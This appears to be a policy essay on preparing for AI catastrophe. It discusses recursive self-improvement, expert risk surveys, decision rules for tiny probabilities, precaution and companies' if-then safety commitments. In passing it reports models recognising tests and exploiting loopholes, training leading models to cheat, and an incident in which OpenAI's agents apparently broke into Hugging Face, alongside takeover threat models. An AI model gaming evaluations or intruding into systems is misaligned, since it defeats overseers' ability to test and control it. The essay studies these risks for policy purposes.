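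Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI. They break it into links, such as the effect of better AI on research output and the effect of more research on AI. For each link they want the elasticity, the percentage change in the result that follows from a 1% change in the cause. Multiplying the elasticities round the loop shows how much of an improvement in AI comes back as further improvement, so one weak link can hold back the rest. Their back-of-the-envelope calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself, but that they are getting stronger. They also consider that AI systems might get better at tests of AI research without getting much better at other valuable work, which would make an explosion in the measurements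 less alarming.

Two of the economists, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, complain in a note for METR (2026) that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. This may explain some of the disagreement about whether it has begun. It has if the term only means that AI helps to build AI, but not if progress must keep accelerating with no increase in human labour or computing power.

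Anthropic has likewise found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. That finding is not very reassuring, because METR estimates that AI has nearly doubled the speed of the company's research. Faster research may not speed up progress as much if other things, such as computing power, are limiting it, but METR's estimate still suggests that AI is already making a substantial difference.

Better measurements would help but might not settle the matter in time. Ord shows that growth over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how the process will continue. If an AI system improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, extrapolating with the simple formula would give infinite capability, but the same figures also fit a gentler curve that never reaches it. Near the tipping point, a small error in r is enough to confuse fading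 progress with runaway progress, and today's estimates have large errors.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen of the 25 raised the worry that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

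Many of the same people doubted that progress would be explosive. Participants gave technical reasons for doubt in 16 interviews, most often limits on computing power. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves. The rest disagreed about how hard it would be. Most participants at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected it to require new breakthroughs. Fifteen participants distinguished between thinking up research and carrying it out, and they often expected thinking it up to be harder to automate.

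Company researchers explained the disagreement by saying they had watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong, while academics said that companies have investors to impress. Both explanations are plausible, so where someone works is a poor guide to whether they are right.

The interviews are better evidence of what researchers worry about than of how common those worries are. Field et al. invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed may care about the subject more than most. Ten of them came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are also more than a year old, and AI systems have taken over a good deal of research work since.

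Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Keeping the models internal would give a government less warning. In the example with r = 1.5, the government has only six months to respond, so learning of the sign three months late would halve its time.

### Why attack and defence may not speed up together

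AI could also shorten the time it takes to put a protection in place. If it sped up attacks and defences by the same factor, defenders would be no worse off. But AI speeds up only the parts of a job it can do, and those parts may make up more of an attacker's job than a defender's.

Chan and colleagues draw a contrast between vaccines and viruses, which made-up numbers can illustrate. Suppose a vaccine takes 12 months: two for design and ten for testing, manufacturing and distribution. An AI system that could design the vaccine in a day would cut the total to about ten months. Someone designing a virus could save the same two months without facing most of the other ten. The attacker would still have to make the virus in a laboratory, which AI can't do instantly either, so the advantage is not complete.

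In cyber security, an AI system that can find a software flaw for a criminal can also find it for the software's maker, then write and test a patch. Attack and defence could therefore speed up together, at least until the patch is ready. Staff at each hospital then have to install it, perhaps after checking that it won't interfere with medical equipment. Slow adoption hurts defenders at this stage, and WannaCry succeeded because many organisations hadn't installed a patch that was already available.

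The order in which abilities arrive matters too. If models become good at biology before developers have effective safeguards against misuse, there will be a dangerous period, however good the safeguards eventually are. A different order could help. If AI systems become superhuman at mathematics or programming long before they can do everything else, people would have longer to adapt. AI systems may also speed up research on AI safety, but it would be unwise to count on that, because the companies deciding what their systems work on have strong commercial reasons to choose capabilities.

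### Fast progress and sudden jumps

Most of the argument about r concerns fast but smooth progress. Eth and Davidson stress that the software explosion they describe requires only ordinary improvements that come more and more quickly, not a sudden leap. A dangerous ability can also appear abruptly while overall progress remains ordinary.

Suppose that breaking into a power company's network takes 20 steps and that a single mistake ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in about 12% of attempts. If a new version gets each step right 99% of the time, it will succeed in about 82%. Someone who tested only individual steps would see a useful but unremarkable improvement, even though the model had gone from usually failing to usually succeeding at the whole attack.

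Thorstad accepts that AI models sometimes gain abilities suddenly, but he thinks it would take much more argument to show that such leaps could lead to superintelligence. That is a fair reply to people who expect superintelligence to arrive that way. It doesn't help a government worried about attacks on power stations, because a model needs only one dangerous ability to carry them out.

Fast progress also makes sudden jumps more likely. If a company finishes a new model every six months and research runs at ten times today's pace, each model will contain five years of progress at the present rate. Ord worries that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does. A long training run gives people time by slowing the feedback loop, but it could make this problem worse if the company uses it to take one big step instead of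 several small ones.

Officials can watch for general acceleration in the figures that Chan and colleagues want companies to report, but a jump in one ability may not show up until somebody tests the finished model. If that test happens before the company uses or releases the model, people have as long to respond as the company is willing to wait. If it happens afterwards, only protections already in place will help.

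## Weighing unknown probabilities against extreme stakes

A government that puts a protection in place early wastes money if the danger never comes. Waiting is cheaper if a warning arrives in time but could be ruinous if it doesn't. Economists usually compare such choices by expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. For AI, experts disagree widely about the probabilities, and some of the losses have no obvious limit.

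### When it pays to prepare now

Suppose a government can build a protection now or wait for a warning. The choice depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the threat is real
- L, the loss if the threat strikes and nobody has prepared
- e, the share of that loss the protection would prevent
- c, the cost of the protection now
- c′, its cost later
- q, the chance that a warning would leave enough time to build it

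If the government builds now, it pays c whatever happens. If the threat is real, it also suffers the part of the loss that the protection can't prevent. Its expected cost is:

c + p(1 − e)L

If it waits, it pays nothing unless the threat is real. In that case, either the warning comes in time, so the government pays c′ and suffers the reduced loss, or it comes too late and the government suffers the whole loss. The expected cost of waiting is:

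p[q(c′ + (1 − e)L) + (1 − q)L]

Building now is better when the first cost is lower than the second, which simplifies to:

c < p(1 − q)eL + pqc′

The first term on the right is the loss the protection would have prevented when the warning comes too late. The second is the later cost the government avoids by paying now.

Suppose the loss is $10 trillion. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so this loss is equivalent to about a million deaths. The protection would prevent a tenth of the loss and costs $1 billion now or $2 billion later.

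| Chance of the threat (p) | Chance of a timely warning (q) | Most that is worth paying now | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | About $5 billion | Build now |
| 1% | 0.95 | About $0.5 billion | Wait |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | About $0.5 billion | Wait |

Two officials who agree about the size of the danger can therefore reach opposite decisions because one is more confident of a timely warning. With a 50% chance of a timely warning, the government should build now if the chance of the threat is above about 0.2%. If the chance of the threat is 1%, the government should wait only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 90%.

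At p = 1%, the higher price of protection later adds little to what is worth paying now, at most $20 million, because the government will probably never have to pay it. The possibility that protection will come too late is a far better reason for early action than the higher cost later, which people who want early action sometimes cite.

### What the model leaves out

The model counts only the protection's effect on this one threat. Better hospital security also stops ordinary criminals, so its net cost is lower than its price. Other measures do harm. Suppose the authority to shut down data centres raised the chance of some other $10 trillion loss, such as a permanent seizure of power, by 0.05 percentage points. The expected cost would be $5 billion, enough to cancel the benefit in the first row of the table.

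Governments can also pay for a design now and build later, or improve their monitoring. In the first row, the best decision is to spend $1 billion now. If better monitoring raised q from 0.5 to 0.95, the government could wait instead, at an expected cost of about $0.52 billion. The monitoring would therefore be worth up to $0.48 billion, even though it prevents no harm by itself.

The model also has no false alarms, whereas a real government that acts on every warning will sometimes pay for precautions it didn't need. It uses a single number for the loss, although the harm from an AI disaster could range from a few billion dollars in damage to the death of everyone, and some people would not accept a dollar value for freedom.

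### What experts estimate

One way to estimate p is to ask people who study the subject. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025.

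For each risk they knew about, the experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm within five years, from negligible to catastrophic, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a comparable intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

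Without new measures, the experts on average gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and power centralization an 18.0% chance. Dangerous capabilities include deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether a person misuses them or an AI system goes wrong. With pragmatic measures, the two estimates fell to 12% and 11%. The estimate for misalignment, perhaps the category closest to loss of control, fell from about 17% to 9%.

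Eighteen of the 24 risks got at least 10% without new measures, and it is tempting to combine them. If 18 independent dangers each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to draw this conclusion. They did not ask for the combined probability, and the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, so adding the figures may count the same disaster twice. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

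### How far to trust the numbers

The definition of a catastrophe covers losses of very different sizes. At $10 million a life, a million deaths amount to $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion financial loss that also qualifies. In the timing model, with p = 21.5% and an even chance of a timely warning, a protection that prevents a tenth of the loss is worth about $108 billion if the catastrophe costs $10 trillion, but only about $1.3 billion if it costs $100 billion. If pragmatic measures had already reduced p to 12%, the protection's value in the $100 billion case would fall to $0.7 billion, so a government should not spend another $1 billion on it. The survey can't show which loss the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

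The power centralization category also covers much more than a seizure of power. It includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and a rise in inequality, which are more likely and less terrible, so the 18% is not an estimate of the chance that someone will use AI to become a dictator.

The choice of experts may have pushed the estimates up. People who answer surveys about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and these experts rated only the risks they specialised in. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and as few as 34 rated some of the risks. All 24 risks got more than 5% even with pragmatic measures. The survey format may partly explain this, since people with 100 points to spread over five boxes may be reluctant to leave one empty.

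Forecasters have given much lower figures for larger disasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues cite its estimate of a roughly 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. They also cite tournament estimates of a 0.01% to 0.35% chance, by 2030, of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, rather than the one million in their own definition. The higher death toll explains some of the gap, but specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People who are good at predicting elections may not be good at predicting a disaster with no precedent, and the 2022 forecasters answered before ChatGPT came out.

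Narayanan and Kapoor would leave such figures out of policy. Price thinks nobody can avoid relying on rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. A government that refuses to estimate p but decides to wait has acted as though p were low or q were high. It can, however, use a range instead of a single estimate. If it thinks p is between 0.1% and 10%, then with an even chance of a timely warning the protection is worth between $0.5 billion and $50 billion. Whatever p is within that range, a $100 million measure is worth buying and a $100 billion one is not. The disagreement about p changes the decision only for measures that cost between $0.5 billion and $50 billion.

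A large enough loss can justify buying protection now even at the lowest tournament estimate, p = 0.01%. At $10 million a life, 800 million deaths would cost $8 quadrillion, many times what the world produces in a year. With an even chance of a timely warning, a protection that prevented a tenth of this loss would be worth about $40 billion, so the government should buy it for $1 billion. If it prevented only a thousandth of the loss, it would be worth $0.4 billion and the government should wait.

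So e, the share of the loss that a measure prevents, can matter as much as p, but far fewer people have tried to estimate it. Saeri and colleagues' two scenarios imply that a package of pragmatic measures would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 44%. However, the researchers did not ask which measures would work, and each expert may have imagined a different package.

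### When the loss has no limit

If a loss can be as large as anyone cares to claim, even an absurdly small probability can justify almost any sacrifice. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, illustrates this with a robber who has forgotten his gun. He asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance (10^-16) that the man can and will do it. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18). The expected repayment is:

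10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 happy days

Pascal can find no mistake in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. He wouldn't have kept it by being more sceptical, because the mugger could have promised more. Likewise, if L has no limit in the timing model, a government should pay any price for a measure with any chance of helping, unless it is certain of a timely warning.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint. The stranger's argument doesn't require magic, only a tiny chance that an everyday action will affect the long-term future of humanity. That future could be so large that the expected value of giving the stranger a pint is enormous.

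*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) suggests that before acting on a claim of extreme stakes and unknown probability, people should be confident that they can put a lower limit on the probability and an upper limit on the impact. They should also look for other dangers for which probability times impact is at least as high. Pascal's mugger would fail these checks because he offers no evidence for a minimum probability, he can raise the payoff at will, and any other stranger could make the same promise. The paper is equally critical of people who look only at the probability, and calls CERN scientists "naive" for having argued that a physics experiment was safe enough because the chance of disaster was small.

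### Ignoring very small probabilities

*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* proposes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, Pascal would then refuse to hand over his wallet for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. Most people already do roughly this, and Britain's National Security Risk Assessment applies the same kind of cutoff.

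Almost any danger looks small if someone divides it finely enough. Suppose officials ignore anything less likely than one in a million, and an AI system could cause a catastrophe in 100 ways, each with a chance of one in two million. Officials who assess each way separately will ignore them all, but the combined chance of catastrophe is about one in 20,000, which is 50 times the cutoff. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities comes at a "hefty cost" to rational decision-making.

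A more careful rule might avoid this problem, but Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version has one of two faults. Either it still lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs decide some choices, or it leads people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with these preferences could pay for each exchange and end up with the option they started with. Adjusting the cutoff to the context doesn't avoid both faults.

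*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why a comfortable rule is hard to find. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, which looks like a good trade. He then offers 100 years for a further 0.1% cut in the probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades that each seemed sensible, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of an unimaginably long life, and dies that night.

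Someone who accepts every trade of one ticket for another with a slightly lower chance of a larger prize is reckless. Refusing at some point means letting a 0.1% cut in the probability outweigh a gain of any size, which Beckstead and Thomas call timid. The only other option is to deny that the last ticket must be better than the first if each is better than the one before. They show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must accept at least one of these results.

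The same choice arises with harms. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Jeffrey Sanford Russell, 2021) describes the reckless view as holding that, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. One could reject this by putting a ceiling on how bad things can get. But if badness reached its ceiling at a billion deaths, a 1% chance of eight billion deaths would be preferable to a 1.001% chance of one billion. Beckstead and Thomas are especially doubtful about ceilings on harm, since additional suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it.

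*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) develops a more permissive theory that starts from the principle of stochastic dominance. This principle rules out an option only if another is at least as likely to reach every level of success, and more likely to reach some. Giving up the wallet slightly raises Pascal's chance of an enormous reward but makes him less likely to do at least moderately well. If that choice is considered by itself, the principle permits him to either give up the wallet or keep it. It would therefore give no guidance to a government facing a similar choice.

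Philosophers haven't agreed on how to weigh tiny probabilities of extreme losses, but a government doesn't have to wait for a solution, because all the proposals agree about ordinary probabilities. If the probability of a catastrophe is 1% and the loss would be $10 trillion, a government can decide whether to spend $1 billion on preparation without a theory of tiny probabilities.

### The dismal theorem

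Pascal's mugger makes up his enormous payoff, but scientific analysis of a real danger can produce similarly extreme stakes. The economist Martin Weitzman found that uncertainty about a danger such as climate change can make the expected loss infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

The expected loss depends on how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a $1 trillion loss, and each loss ten times as large is 100 times less likely. The expected losses are then $100 billion, $10 billion, $1 billion and so on, which add up to about $111 billion, so very large disasters make little difference to the total. But if each tenfold larger loss is only ten times less likely, every step adds another $100 billion and the total grows without limit.

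A probability distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that disasters outside people's experience tend to have fat tails. Scientists have little or no data on extremes, so they are unsure how widely the outcomes vary. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the estimated probability of very bad outcomes. Weitzman used 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide to estimate roughly a 5% chance that warming would eventually exceed 10 °C and a 1% chance that it would exceed 20 °C. He called these estimates "unbelievably crude".

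The theorem also relies on risk aversion, meaning that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. In the mathematical form Weitzman uses, a dollar's value rises without limit as people approach having nothing. If the tail is fat enough, the expected value of having a little more to live on becomes infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't give a usable answer. Weitzman gets a finite answer by putting a price on the survival of civilisation, much as regulators put one on a life. That price is presumably very large, and the result depends heavily on it.

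Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that a fat tail alone isn't enough. He uses a simplified model in which the probability of having only a small amount x left to live on falls in proportion to x^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. If α measures risk aversion and is above 1, the expected loss of well-being is finite when:

α < k + 2

It is finite with α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but infinite with α = 3.5 and k = 1. So the conclusion depends on exactly how averse people are to risk, which economists can't measure precisely, and on the shape of a tail that nobody has observed.

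Nordhaus also finds the assumption about risk aversion unrealistic. Suppose an asteroid could destroy everything and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. People who valued survival infinitely would pay even if the chance of an impact were one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept very small chances of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive.

His other objection is more useful for AI. The theorem concerns how bad the future might be, but a government has to decide what to do about it. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect the choice of policy, however terrible they would be. In the timing model, L matters only through eL, the part of the loss that the measure would prevent. A rule requiring companies to report how they use AI in their own research might help people notice a loss of control, but the possibility of a superintelligence that no rule could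 stop does not strengthen the case for that rule.

Nordhaus suggests a test for whether the rarest events dominate a decision, using earthquakes as an example. A city might first plan for the largest earthquake it expects in a century and ban building within 100 metres of the fault, then repeat the calculation for rarer, larger earthquakes. If the safe distance soon stops changing, the city can ignore still rarer ones. If the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the rarest events dominate and there is no best policy. Planners could apply the same test to AI by adding more extreme scenarios and checking whether their preferred measures stop changing.

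He concludes that nobody has yet found a real case in which unlikely extreme outcomes outweigh every other consideration, though he thinks rare disasters deserve careful attention. For climate, he could draw on evidence about the distant past and records of economic collapses. AI has no comparable record, so his reassurance about extreme outcomes applies less well to AI than his point about policy does.

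### Rules that don't depend on a precise probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes four challenges to the standard theory of expected utility: unlimited value, goods that people can't compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. AI policy raises all four, so a government might prefer a decision rule that relies less on multiplying probabilities by utilities.

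A law could require developers to hold a licence to train the most capable models and let officials suspend the licence if a model looks dangerous. If it had the same effects as the protection in the timing model, it would cost $1 billion and prevent a tenth of a $10 trillion loss. With a 1% chance of the threat and a 95% chance of a timely warning, passing the law now would be worth only about $0.5 billion by expected loss. That is less than its cost, so the government should wait.

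The precautionary principle might lead to a different decision. Governments agreed in the Rio Declaration of 1992 that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. If the same principle applied to AI, a developer couldn't oppose the licence merely because nobody has proved that rogue AI is possible. But the principle wouldn't show that the government should pass the law, because someone would still have to decide whether a $1 billion measure against an uncertain danger is cost-effective.

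Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. A developer would have to show that a model was safe before training it. Since tests can't reliably show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, this could amount to a ban.

Price defends an uneven burden of proof with two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one would be much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Price thinks AI resembles the emergency room, so setting aside the risk of extinction requires a much stronger case than taking it seriously.

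This is a persuasive argument for investigating a danger, but the licensing law also gives officials power over a technology that could help them stay in office. People usually have good reason to demand strong evidence, as the court does, before granting someone state power. A government that followed the strong version of the principle would have to forbid the model because nobody has shown that it is safe, and also reject the law because nobody can show that officials will never abuse it.

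The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to strong precaution in general. Every choice carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks forbids them all, including doing nothing. People who think the principle gives a clear answer are usually looking at only one of the dangers. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, Germany closed reactors early and burned more coal than it would have otherwise. The closures reduced a small risk of a nuclear accident but increased air pollution.

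Sunstein proposes a narrower principle for catastrophes. Governments should focus closely on the worst outcomes even when they are unlikely, and they may pay more than the expected loss to avoid them, as householders do when they buy insurance. But they must count what the precaution costs and any catastrophe it might cause, and they should choose the cheapest measure that works. In the licensing case, a government could decide that protection worth $0.5 billion on average justifies a $1 billion premium. It would also have reason to limit the licence to a few models, allow appeals to a court and set an expiry date. His approach leaves a lot to judgement, since it gives no formula for the size of the premium.

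Maximin gives a much more definite answer. Like minimax, the rule from the climate debate, it compares options only by their worst outcomes. If the government waits, the worst outcome is a $10 trillion loss, because the threat is real and the warning comes too late. If it passes the law now, the worst outcome is a $9 trillion loss plus the cost of the law. Under maximin, the government should therefore pass the law if it costs less than $1 trillion, even if the chance of the threat is one in a billion.

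The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it reasonable only in unusual circumstances, when people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about what they could gain above a guaranteed minimum, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. AI policy might meet the first and last conditions. It is much harder to argue that people should care little about the gains they would give up, if those gains include medicines that could save millions of lives.

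Maximin's recommendation also depends on which disasters people include. In the calculation above, the only disaster is rogue AI. If officials could use the licence to give one company or one ruler permanent control of AI, the law has a terrible worst outcome too. The decision then depends on whether permanent rule by a dictator is worse than permanent rule by an AI system. Under maximin, someone who thinks the dictator is worse should reject the law, however unlikely the abuse is. Maximin lets people avoid estimating probabilities, but only by giving a remote danger the same weight as a likely one.

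In this example, Sunstein's approach seems the most reasonable because it lets the government insure against a disaster while also counting the dangers of the law. But officials still need at least a rough idea of how likely abuse is compared with a loss of control to decide whether an expiry date and a right of appeal make the law safe enough.

### Are these dangers like Pascal's mugging?

Critics sometimes dismiss warnings about rogue AI as a version of Pascal's mugging, in which huge stakes make up for a negligible probability. Price replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. The figures support him. Christiano's figure for the next year alone was 4%, and Hinton had earlier estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI could end humanity within 30 years, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying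 us*. Even the lowest tournament estimate, 0.01% by 2030 for a disaster that kills 800 million people, is a trillion times the probability that Pascal gave his mugger.

A high estimate isn't evidence by itself. A mugger could claim a 10% chance as easily as he claims magical powers. Rogue AI differs from the mugging because people can investigate it. They can examine how training leads models to cheat and study incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. These may turn out to be poor guides to more powerful systems, but they give a reason to take the danger more seriously than the mugger's promise.

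Power concentration looks even less like Pascal's mugging. People have seized power and ignored courts many times without AI, and historians can study how often they succeeded and what stopped them. Whether AI would make such a regime impossible to remove is speculative. Someone who thinks that unlikely can still support limits on automated forces, because an ordinary dictatorship is bad enough to be worth preventing.

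Some arguments for particular measures come close to Pascal's mugging. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% and a small donation would reduce it by one part in a billion. The donation changes the probability by only 10^-11, so it looks worthwhile only if the loss is astronomically large. A law that reduces the same danger by a tenth changes the probability by one in a thousand, and people routinely insure against risks of that size. A single action can have a tiny effect on a large danger, so each measure needs its own evidence that it would work.

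Pascal's mugging also arises if someone treats one danger as infinitely bad. If a permanent AI takeover is infinitely bad, any measure that makes it slightly less likely is worth any increase in the risk of dictatorship. But someone could argue on the same grounds that a permanent dictatorship is infinitely bad, and we can't use expected loss to choose between two infinite losses. Comparing the two dangers therefore requires treating both as finite.

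The case for modest preparation doesn't depend on infinite or astronomical losses. The $10 trillion loss in the timing model leaves out future generations, yet the $1 billion protection is still worth buying if the danger is more than 0.2% likely, the protection would prevent a tenth of the loss, and the chance of a timely warning is at most 50%. Many experts would accept the first condition, but the other two are harder to establish. Someone who puts the danger at 1% and still wants to wait has to believe there is at least a 90% chance that a warning would come early enough and people would act on it.

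## Would warnings and safety thresholds trigger action in time?

Waiting for a warning works only if someone notices the danger, the people in charge believe it, and they act while there is still time to get a protection ready. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, all three would succeed only about half the time (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51). For a 90% chance overall, each step would need about a 97% chance.

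### The evidence dilemma

Noticing a danger early is hard because AI changes faster than people can study it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that could be hard to undo, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a serious danger.

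More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations. Its timetable illustrates the dilemma in a small way, since it came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. Anyone who consulted it in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, was relying on evidence at least seven months old.

Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence for some dangers, such as harm from AI-generated media, but only laboratory studies, modelling and theory for others. AI models often do better in tests than in practical work, because tests leave out the complications of real tasks. Models also increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Officials therefore have reason to doubt both alarming and reassuring results.

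### Smoke without a fire alarm

People may not act even on good evidence, as Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students sitting alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time. In five of the eight groups made up of three real students, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough.

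Yudkowsky thinks such people fear looking foolish more than wasting time. Each student tried to seem calm while checking how the others reacted, and saw only people who seemed calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

He expected no equivalent for AGI, because people can always explain a milestone away. When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the win showed partly that AI had improved and partly that chess was easier to automate than many had thought. People also can't count on experts to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. One reader of the essay compared the wait to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Even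 just before the roll that shows a 1, a player should still expect to need 20 more rolls.

At a conference, most members of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky then asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future did not come from any worked-out view of how AI would progress.

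His argument is strongest for AGI, which people define differently and may not recognise when they see it. A government worried about power stations needs to know whether a model can break into a power company's network. Testers can investigate that directly, if imperfectly, even when people disagree about whether AGI is near.

Embarrassment also seems less of an obstacle than it was in 2017. Heads of government now invite Hinton to tell them about the danger, and Christiano can predict a high risk of takeover in a public lecture. Yudkowsky thought such warnings might become respectable at a late stage, but he expected experts to keep disagreeing even then. Experts do still disagree, so a politician who isn't embarrassed to act has to decide which of them to believe.

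### Agreeing on the response beforehand

Another reader replied that people leave a building when the alarm rings partly because schools drill them to do it. People could perhaps train themselves to respond to an agreed sign of danger from AI, even if the choice of sign was somewhat arbitrary. If-then commitments apply a similar idea to companies and governments. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, explains how one might work for chemical and biological weapons:

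- **The threshold.** A model can advise an attacker so well that the attacker would have a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The attacker has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
- **The test.** Ideally, researchers would give the model to people like this and compare them with a group that didn't have it. They can't do that with real weapons, so they use harmless substitutes or, more often, simple questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser.
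- **The measure.** The company may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the company can't do this, it must not release the model or even keep it.

People who disagree about when the danger will come can still accept such a commitment. But a company still needs a forecast unless it really is willing to stop, because safeguards take time to prepare. If it starts work on them only when its model crosses the threshold, it has to stop until they are ready. Karnofsky suggests acting when tests show that the ability is near, which leaves a buffer. He also suggests that companies estimate when they will reach the threshold and hire enough people to have the safeguards ready by then. The right size for the buffer depends on how quickly models improve, which people also disagree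 about.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments alone to keep companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He hoped companies would test the commitments first, and governments could base regulations on them from about 2026. He warned that if dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, people should not assume the commitments would be good enough by then. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, so he is not a neutral observer.

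### What became of the commitments

By late 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a safety framework, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most of the measures in these frameworks were voluntary. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's count that, of 12 published policies, nine set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development.

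Anthropic's policy once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the unconditional pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while careless ones carry on, the world may be no safer. Karnofsky had suggested a different exception for this situation, which applied when a rival outside the commitments was close to building a more capable model. But AI companies are nearly always in close competition, so a promise to pause only with a clear lead may rarely apply.

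The same version dropped cyberattacks from its list of thresholds. An earlier version had named them as a possible danger and left the exact threshold for later. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI did have cyber thresholds, but Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm a model would be expected to cause, while OpenAI's depend on what the model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

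OpenAI classifies a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful software flaws. A model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. About seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model.

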